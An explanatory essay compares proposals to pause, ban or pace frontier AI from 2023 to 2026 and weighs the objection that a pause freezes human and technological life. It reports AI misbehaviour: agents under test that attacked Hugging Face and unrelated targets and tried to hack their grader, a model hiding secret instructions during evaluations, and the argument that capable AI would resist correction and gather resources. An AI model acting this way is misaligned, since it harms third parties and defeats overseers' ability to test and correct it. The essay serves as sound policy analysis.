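# Proposals to pause or delay advanced AI, and the charge that they freeze human and technological life

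## What has been proposed and what the freeze charge says

Proposals to pause or delay advanced AI would slow, halt or forbid the building of artificial intelligence more capable than today's. They concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Campaigners and researchers published the first widely signed proposal in March 2023. By late 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, the head of one of them and two members of the US Congress had added their own. Opponents object on many grounds, including national rivalry and disbelief in the danger. One objection, the freeze charge, is that a pause holds human life and technology in their present state and treats that state as safe or good. How strong this objection is depends a good deal on which proposal the critic has in mind.

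### How companies build frontier AI, and why chips make a slowdown possible

A frontier system is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous amount of text and other data, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the next piece of data. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for useful answers and completed tasks. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and they often find out what a model can do only after training it.

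Engineers can count the arithmetic operations all this takes, and lawmakers can write the count into a rule. An American bill described below would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second and in practice perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand such chips would therefore need about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations (10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds), and sixteen would need about fifty years. Clusters of the larger size fill big buildings, use a lot of power and depend on chips that very few firms can make, so a government can find and count them, which it could not do with ideas. The limit is imperfect, though, because better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Chips or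 methods that accumulate during a pause may also allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends, a problem known as overhang.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, which can include behaviour the developers never wanted. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. Some advocates of a halt think this would create an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

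The use of AI to build AI has made these worries more urgent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the code at major AI companies. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI improves its own successors, and in its full form no human takes part.

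### The proposals

A pause temporarily halts some defined AI work, and its sponsors intend to lift the halt on a set date or when a condition is met. A conditional ban has no end date and is lifted only if stated conditions are met, such as scientific agreement on safety. Pacing slows the growth of AI capability without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. Newspapers often use "pause" for all three.

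The best-known pause proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter's page lists 31,810 signatures. Stronger demands came in 2025. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In October, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a conditional ban, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In November, Aaron Scher and colleagues, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft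 treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Most of the proposals of 2026 came from inside the industry. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan in September, and on 30 November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned it into five principles for legislation. The exception came from Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September that combines a pause with a permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) summarises the bill's terms on a single page.

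| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What lifts it | Who enforces it | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least 6 months | The end of the period, which the signatories wanted labs to spend on shared safety protocols | The labs, in a verifiable way; governments by moratorium if the labs do not act | Other AI research; systems already on the market |
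| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Work towards superintelligence anywhere, including research into more efficient methods | Indefinitely | No date or test fixed in advance | Governments under a treaty, by force in the last resort | Small holdings of chips; monitored use of larger ones |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Not stated | Everything short of superintelligence |
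| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations; research that leads towards superintelligence | No end date | A finding that development can go on without catastrophic risk | A coalition led by the United States and China, which tracks chips and checks their use | Current AI applications; smaller training runs, some under monitoring |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Not applicable | Nobody yet; the US government would support an international effort to build the tools | All present work |
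| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Superintelligence permanently; the rest until federal rules exist | For the pause, a working regulator with rules and model reviews; for the ban, only a new law | A new cabinet-level agency, with prison terms of up to 20 years | Systems below the bill's threshold |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No training; capabilities grow more slowly | No fixed term | For each model, adequate time for safeguards, which outside evaluators confirm | Companies with evaluators inside them; later, governments | Model training and technical progress |
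| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger new model to improve its successor; training or release of models that fail a safety standard | 60–90 days per model, which an agency may extend | The end of the wait; for a blocked model, meeting the standard | Public authorities under a new law | Other uses of the new model |

The 2023 letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) denies that the call implies a ban on all AI research and development, and says it targets a very small pool of systems. But the letter called for a pause of at least six months that was "public and verifiable", and if the labs would not agree to one, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Three years later, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data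 Center Moratorium Act* quoted that last passage in support of a different measure. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards, but would leave existing data centres running and let training continue.

The draft treaty would cap training at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold that Landes reports for the American bill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat, by the same methods, a training run that OpenAI finished in 2022. Scher and colleagues would also require registration of any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight of the most advanced chips from 2024.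 Either plan might subject a university laboratory with a few servers to inspection, which the 2023 letter would hardly have done.

"Pacing the Frontier" has the mildest terms of these proposals. Its signatories want the US government to back an international project to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted chief executives and chief scientists among the first 1,134 signatories, and the total had reached 1,224 by the time Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Most company heads had not signed the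 earlier letters. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists Elon Musk as the only company head who supported the 2023 pause and, as of October 2025, lists none who supported the Statement on Superintelligence.

The reach of the Sanders–Casar bill depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. In their summary, Sanders and Casar define it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks later they gave a different wording, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In that version, the system must exceed human performance "across most domains", or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. A model that only equals people at many kinds of work would meet the first definition but perhaps not the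 second. Both definitions are broader than the usual sense of the word. Under the pause half of the bill, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment even after the new rules arrive, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. In November 2026 both chambers' versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027 if neither passes first.

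Amodei's plan is the one that readers most often mistake for a pause. He writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models while third parties confirm that they have done so. His three steps, which need not come strictly in order, are these:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
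2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

The November sequel sets out five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes most fully. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government bodies or accredited third parties would test and audit the models, and authorities could block training, internal use or release. The law would require companies to have embedded evaluators. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Safety standards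 would rise with capability. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait itself and has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

People who want a full stop consider Amodei's pacing proposal too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and estimates that Amodei proposes slowing to 85. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Pacing therefore has some critics who think it does too little and others who think it does too much, and only the second group makes the freeze charge.

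### The freeze charge in four claims

In the sequel, Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that this conflates feasibility with desirability, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The freeze charge is about desirability. Critics who make it think a pause would do harm even if everyone complied and it worked perfectly, so it differs from the objection that "China would not stop", which is about feasibility. These critics often add that advocates of a pause suffer from status quo bias, the preference for the present state of things merely because it is the present state.

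Some people who make the charge reject any delay, while others would accept a short one late in AI development, once there are dangerous systems to study. The charge combines four claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. For example, someone who expects no cures from AI for decades may still think that a "temporary" halt would never end.

*Delay leads to preventable deaths.* People die every day of causes that better medicine could prevent. If frontier AI would bring that medicine sooner, more people would die with each month of delay. This concern is not limited to opponents of slowing AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The charge applies to any proposal that would actually delay capable systems, and more strongly the longer and broader the delay. It applies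 most to Yudkowsky and Soares's ban and the Scher treaty. It applies to the Statement on Superintelligence only if the cures require superintelligence. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have meant about half a year of delay, if it had ended on time.

Pacing would also cause delay, which can be roughly estimated. Häggström supposes, for argument's sake, that after recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude follow before AI reaches the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, or about twelve to eighteen months. These totals are upper limits unless an agency extends the waits, because other preparation for the next model can continue in the meantime. The longer waits would come close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for safety work. According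 to the freeze charge, patients would go without treatment during those same months.

*A pause stops the process by which people solve problems.* The argument is that people learn what is wrong with a technology by building and correcting it, so a halt ends that learning along with the danger, including what people would have learned about safety. This applies most strongly to proposals that stop research as well as training, as Yudkowsky and Soares and the Scher treaty do. It also applies to the Sanders–Casar pause for as long as that lasts. Amodei makes a related point against the 2023 letter, saying that the models of that time were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His own plan lets training continue, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to it, though the waiting period does forbid one kind of experiment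 with the newest model for some weeks. The data centre moratorium would affect this learning only indirectly, through a shortage of computing power.

*A temporary halt becomes permanent.* A pause with an end date can be extended by anyone who can set a new date, and a pause with a condition lasts until somebody certifies that the condition is met. The Sanders–Casar pause ends when a new agency is "up and running" and has rules in place, which depends on money, appointments and lawsuits. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't say who would declare that scientific consensus exists. Even Amodei's 60 to 90 days can be extended if the agency decides to. The six-month letter had the firmest end, but it still said "at least". Yudkowsky and Soares never promised an early end, so a critic of their proposal has to argue that an indefinite ban would outlast any good reason for it.

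Some critics charge that a pause protects those who hold power now, because whoever is ahead when the race stops, or slows by agreement, stays ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made this charge against Amodei's sequel within hours. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that rules for laboratories that can afford armies of lawyers would let the incumbents write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei had nothing to say about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. His complaint is about both leading companies and governments, and the proposals differ in which they favour. Pacing would leave today's leading companies in place and have them coordinate. The Sanders–Casar bill would let a federal agency decide which systems reach the public, and the Scher treaty would give the United States and China the leading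 role in deciding for everyone else. In the extreme case, critics fear lock-in, in which values, institutions or rulers become fixed and later people cannot change them.

Some advocates of a halt share part of this suspicion. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, warn that case-by-case approval of models could turn into "safety-washing or regulatory capture". "Pacing the Frontier" would stop nothing today, so the claims about lives and about learning don't apply to it until somebody uses the tools it asks for. The claim about power already applies, because the signatories leave open who would decide when to use those tools.

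## The case for slowing or halting frontier AI

People who want to slow or halt frontier AI mostly accept that delay has drawbacks. They think it is justified because companies may soon build systems that nobody can control, and researchers could use the time to prevent that. They disagree about how much time researchers would need. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that no one can build superintelligence safely with anything like present methods, so they want a worldwide ban. Others think careful developers might be able to build it safely with more time, and want companies and governments to be able to slow down when the evidence justifies it.

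### Why some people want a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *The Problem* gives a short version of the reasoning behind their position. It starts from the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. Once people have automated a task, computers have usually gone on to do it far better and faster than any person. In the board game Go, programs went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training without any human games. Machines also have a hardware advantage, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company that wants ten times the computing power can often just connect ten times as many chips. Recursive self-improvement could then widen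 the gap, so MIRI expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. Go is better evidence that progress won't stop at the human level than that superintelligence will follow quickly, because a Go program can play millions of practice games and always knows who won, while much scientific work has to wait for slow experiments.

MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would behave as though it had goals, which doesn't require feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has neither, yet it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and when its opponent blocks one plan it finds another. Companies want AI that can finish long projects despite surprises, and that takes the same persistence. But a persistent system has reason to treat interference as an obstacle, because it won't reach its present goal if people switch it off or retrain it to pursue a different one. Money,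 computing power and influence also help with almost any goal. A capable enough system might therefore resist correction and gather resources even if nobody had given it a survival instinct. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

The argument depends on the claim that developers can't choose an AI system's goals, which is its most disputed step. Many different goals could produce the same high-scoring behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste helped them pass on their genes until people invented junk food. Similarly, a model might acquire a stand-in for what its developers wanted, and the two might lead to different behaviour only once the model was much more capable. Picking the right goal is called outer alignment, and getting any chosen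 goal into the system is called inner alignment. MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that outer alignment hardly matters yet.

Tests offer limited reassurance, because a system that can recognise a test can behave well until it ends. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed that a model trained with secret instructions could hide them during evaluations. Nobody can predict which goals a superintelligence would have. The edition of MIRI's *The problem* (2025) on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that most possible goals would be very bad for humans, so this uncertainty doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one.

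MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in aggressively and soon. Few people outside the institute give an estimate that high. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, said he would tell governments the risk was 10% within twenty years, but that he personally thought it was above 50%. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in a 2023 debate, put the risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2%.

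Belrose's figure is low largely because she rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution could not directly change the connections in a brain, but developers can read and change every weight in a network. The training algorithm acts on all of those weights at once, so she would expect it to weaken any part of a network that worked on a hostile plan without improving the score. Models also learn human concepts and values from an enormous amount of human writing. MIRI answers that developers can read the weights without understanding them. It quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who agreed that researchers don't understand how neural networks work.

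Nobody has built a system far beyond human ability, so neither side has evidence about such systems. Today's models mostly do what people ask, roughly as Belrose expected, but in 2026 some also did dangerous things that nobody had asked for. That makes 90% hard to defend as a measurement, without making 1 or 2% any easier to defend. Few people would board an aeroplane with even a 2% chance of crashing.

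### Why a mistake might be final

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and fixing it. AI companies do the same when they release a model, see how it misbehaves and train the next one differently. MIRI argues that this approach would fail with superintelligence, because some problems would first appear in a system already powerful enough to prevent its own correction. Developers would have to solve those problems on what MIRI calls the "first critical try". Soares has compared the task to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch.

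If that is right, halting AI unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than wrongly letting it proceed. If governments halt AI and the danger turns out to be small, they can lift the halt, and companies can build the same systems some years late. But if governments let companies go ahead and the danger turns out to be real, there may be nobody left to change the policy. Waiting keeps both options open, which is most useful when people expect to learn something in the meantime. If researchers could find out within two years whether an alignment method works, a society could act on the answer only if it had not already built the system.

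A needless halt is less reversible than it first looks. A government can lift it but can't bring back the patients who died during it, and lifting it may be harder than imposing it was. The argument from irreversibility would also, on its own, justify waiting forever, because some risk will always remain. It needs the further premise that each year of waiting lowers the risk by enough to be worth the delay.

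How hard it would be to recover from a mistake also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. If each generation is only a little stronger than the last, developers can use the older, well-tested one to check the new one, and failures will be small enough to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a sudden jump would be the deadly case, but they expect one. The risk therefore depends heavily on how fast AI can improve AI.

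### The argument for building brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, argues in a March 2026 essay from much weaker premises than the case for a ban requires. He starts from the fact that safety work takes time. At every stage of AI development, researchers have to learn enough about the current systems to make the next ones safe. If the next ones arrive too soon, this effort fails, and at a high enough level of capability the failure could kill or disempower everyone. AI can do much of this research, and Carlsmith hopes it will, because human researchers are few and slow, but it still matters how much time the AI has to do it.

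It follows that in some realistic scenarios people survive only if somebody slows down. An opponent can deny that such scenarios exist, but one who accepts them and still rejects every way of slowing down has, Carlsmith writes, a position that amounts to "our plan is to die" whenever one of them comes about. He concludes that societies should now build the means to slow down, so that they can use them if stronger evidence of danger appears. This doesn't commit anyone to stopping today. The employees' letter of July 2026 rests on the same idea. Its signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026).

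A company can slow down on its own to some extent. If it is ahead of its rivals, it can use its lead to do safety work, but that lead may be only a few months. It can also leave the race and publish its safety research, but the companies still racing would go on creating the danger. Carlsmith therefore thinks collective restraint matters most. Within one country, he would regulate AI developers somewhat like nuclear power stations and airlines. A company would have to present detailed evidence that its next step is safe, and it couldn't proceed until a neutral third party had certified this. He is more hopeful about such rules than about agreements between rival countries, where no neutral regulator exists.

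His version of restraint is also less like a freeze than the ban. He would have regulators apply new safety standards at each new level of capability and let development continue when companies meet them, rather than impose one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Alignment research on real AI systems, which he considers the main purpose of slowing down, would continue throughout. He thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence. He also criticises advocates who talk as though a delay were worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how fast the delay reduces the risk. He concedes that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and that what people learn later might show it isn't worthwhile.

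Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies have often held back valuable technologies. Concern about safety or ethics has slowed nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She thinks people wrongly treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. These examples show that restraint and very large efforts are both possible, but not that restraint is wise. Grace's list includes the American drug regulator's ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that caused about 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. A critic could just as well cite that ban to show the harm caution can do.

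### Two countries and a race

Carlsmith, drawing on earlier work by Grace, doubts that a race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Many people think restraint between rival countries is hopeless because they believe the countries are in this situation.

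He asks the reader to imagine being one of two countries. If you build superintelligence and your rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order you lead. If your rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of a world order your rival leads. If neither of you rushes, the eventual chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order that follows is somewhere between those two orders.

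If extinction is worth 0 to you and the world order you lead is worth 1, rushing against a slow rival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If both countries go slowly, the result is worth 0.9 × *s*, where *s* is the value you put on the shared order. Going slowly is therefore your best reply to a slow rival when 0.9 × *s* is more than 0.5, or when *s* is more than about 0.56. So you can think the shared order is much worse than your own and still prefer to go slowly.

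How a country should respond if its rival rushes depends on details that Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first, and that the shared order is worth the average of the two countries' own orders. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to a country that considers its rival's order half as good as its own, and then to one that considers it as bad as extinction.

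| You | Your rival | Value if the rival's order is worth 0.5 | Value if the rival's order is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Rush | Slow | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rush | Rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Slow | Rush | 0.20 | 0 |

A country that rates its rival's order at 0.5 does best by copying the rival. It should go slowly if the rival does (0.675 against 0.50) and rush if the rival rushes (0.35 against 0.20). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag as long as the other does, so neither is tempted to cheat once they trust each other. A country that rates its rival's order at 0 should rush whatever the rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. With these assumptions, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the ratings fall below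 about 0.11, meaning that each country regards the other's victory as almost as bad as extinction.

Trust matters a lot in a stag hunt, but it needn't be complete. With the first country's values, going slowly is the better choice if it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to go slowly too. Carlsmith warns that announcing that a rival will surely cheat may lead it to do so. Neither country should rush at all if, when both rush, both finish their systems and each system is a separate danger. The chance of surviving both is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, less than the 0.20 from staying slow.

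Carlsmith stresses that the example is a weaker guide to real governments than its precise figures suggest. Leaders who don't believe in the danger would rush regardless of what others did, and wouldn't want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that going slowly cuts the risk to 10%. If the shared order is worth 0.75, the first country should wait only if a slowdown brings the risk of extinction below one in three. Whether a slowdown would reduce the risk that far depends on what researchers could achieve with the extra time.

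### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Amodei used to doubt that pauses could achieve much, because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers about stronger ones. He now writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when companies don't. He thinks the extra year or two he hopes to gain could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on running AI companies more carefully, on alignment, on testing, and on interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. He also wants the public to have time to decide how to use the technology. In June he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and complained that AI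 was moving too fast for them.

Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that more time had become urgent as well as useful. One was an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. A large group of these agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had told them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei describes them as acting like a fanatical collective, in which some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and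 the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed similar behaviour by their own agents. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk that its models would go out of control from "very low" to "low".

These incidents show that present training methods can produce agents that pursue a score by harmful means, and that several companies have the problem. This fits MIRI's argument about wrong goals. The incidents don't show that the agents had any lasting aim of gaining power. The forecast of six to twelve months is Amodei's own worry, and he gives no calculation for it. Critics of a pause can also point out that people found the failures, studied them and were able to correct them. Technology normally becomes safer this way, and the process would stop working only if a failure were too large to survive.

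Amodei's other reason is recursive self-improvement. He says that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the incidents. Models do write most of the code at the leading companies, but writing code is only one part of research. If programming took up half of a team's time and AI made it ten times faster, the team would work only about 1.8 times as fast, because its experiments and decisions would take as long as before. So far nobody has found a sustained doubling of the speed of AI research. Carlsmith's case for brakes still holds, since it requires only a realistic chance that development will outrun safety work. The claim that the world must slow down at once depends much more on whether AI is already speeding up research as drastically as Amodei says.

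Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, according to The Indian Express. Both know a lot about the systems but also have companies to protect, so their agreement is only modest evidence. People who want a complete stop dispute Amodei's view of the risks. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that even the safety standard Anthropic wants others to copy is "woefully inadequate". If the critics are right about that, an extra year or two of careful work might be far too little.

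### Would researchers learn much in the time gained?

Belrose went further in 2023, arguing that a pause could make safety research worse. Researchers improve alignment by trial and error. If a pause had confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, she reasoned, they would have tested their ideas on systems that companies could already align pretty well, and learned little about the harder cases. She saw the years before GPT-3's launch in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and in her judgement very little of this work helped with later systems. She expected a pause to have the same effect, with plausible but false ideas becoming entrenched because nobody could test them.

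She also expected some work to continue in secret. Laboratories could operate illegally in countries that had paused and rent computing power in countries that hadn't. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the most likely to leave. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. She cites a rate at which performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, which would make it sixteen times higher after ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, this overhang might produce the sudden jump that she and Yudkowsky both fear.

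Belrose's point about research quality was a strong objection to a long pause in 2023, but it is a weaker objection to slowing down now, because researchers would be studying much more capable models. Amodei in effect accepts the point for 2023 and draws the opposite conclusion for 2026. The idea that a slowdown is worth more when it comes late predates both arguments. In 2022, Grace listed it among the reasons people gave her for not slowing AI yet. On this view, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. The risk is that they have to recognise the last safe moment before they pass it.

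A slowdown could still let researchers work on the best models. Carlsmith wants the rules to allow alignment research on advanced systems, including research done by the AI itself, and to set aside enough computing power for it. Belrose would probably reply that alignment research can't be separated so neatly from capabilities research. Several of the methods that made models safer also made them more useful, and she thinks alignment may be unable to flourish while capabilities research is halted. A regulator would have to decide which experiments count as safety research, and would sometimes decide wrongly or slowly. This problem grows with the strictness of the rules. A treaty that bans whole areas of research would run into it constantly, but companies that wait a few weeks between models would hardly notice it.

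The risk of hidden projects limits how long a slowdown could last. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power would reach the level at which the leader had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow these improvements, because researchers need chips to test new methods, but AI that automates research could speed them up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could use control of chips to hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years. He thinks those years would be the most valuable for alignment research, but he doubts that such a coalition could hold for decades.

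Belrose's point about research quality is beside the point for Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment with either strong or weak models. They think the problem needs people more intelligent than the greatest living geniuses, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains, since scientists would have to develop the techniques, produce the enhanced people, and wait for them to do the work. A ban that relied on counting chips might not hold for that long. Governments would also have to police research into better methods, whose equipment is much harder to spot, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance required much more frightening than the inspection of data centres.

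## The case that a pause freezes human and technological life

Carlsmith treats the policing of research as a frightening downside of a long ban. Critics who say a pause would freeze human and technological life see the loss of research as the main harm. Some argue that people survive by solving problems, and that a halt would make this harder. Others think that people who fear AI mostly fear a future unlike the present, and that a society ruled by this fear would eventually stop much more than AI. Several of these ideas come from books that predate the debate about frontier AI.

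### Why standing still might be dangerous

The American writer Virginia Postrel (1998), in *The Future and Its Enemies*, sorts people by their attitude to the future instead of as left or right. Supporters of dynamism want an open-ended society, in which people make progress by trial and error and nobody can predict the result. Supporters of stasis want a controlled society "that changes only with permission from some central authority". They are either reactionaries, who value stability and want to restore an earlier way of life, or technocrats, who value control and accept change as long as experts direct it.

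AEI's *Progress and Its Enemies* explains that Postrel's distrust of technocrats owes much to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run a complex system is spread among so many people that no single authority can collect it all. One of Postrel's examples is a plan by American officials in 1974 to ration petrol. Drivers would have got 33 gallons a month in cities with good public transport and 37 in cities with fair public transport. She also lists new technologies that people had campaigned to ban or control, including mobile phones, MRI scanners and data encryption, and most readers today would be glad those campaigns failed.

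David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, gives a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity*, which came out in 2011. He calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice, because its customs discourage new ideas. In a dynamic society, people propose new ideas and criticise old ones. Deutsch thinks a static society only looks safe. Its members consider it immoral to do anything that people haven't "tried and tested many times before", and they overlook benefits that might outweigh the risks. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

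1. People can't foresee many of the problems they will face, and new problems arrive whether or not anyone innovates.
2. People solve problems with knowledge, and enough knowledge would let them do anything that the laws of nature allow.
3. They gain knowledge by proposing ideas, trying them out and correcting the mistakes.
4. A society that stops doing this has to meet new problems with old knowledge, so it is more exposed to disaster than one that keeps learning.

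A village that lives exactly as its ancestors did, for example, has no defence against a new plague, while a society with laboratories may find a vaccine in time. Deutsch argues that even the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid an action until they know it is safe, supports innovation. More knowledge would have helped past civilisations that collapsed, and nobody can be sure that today's civilisation already knows enough, so a truly cautious society would keep innovating.

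According to CEI's *Enemies of the Stasis*, Postrel ends her book with the example of China, which went from world leader to backwater in a few centuries as its bureaucracy gained power. Historians still disagree about why China fell behind, so the example is more an illustration of the argument than proof of it.

### Andreessen's version for AI

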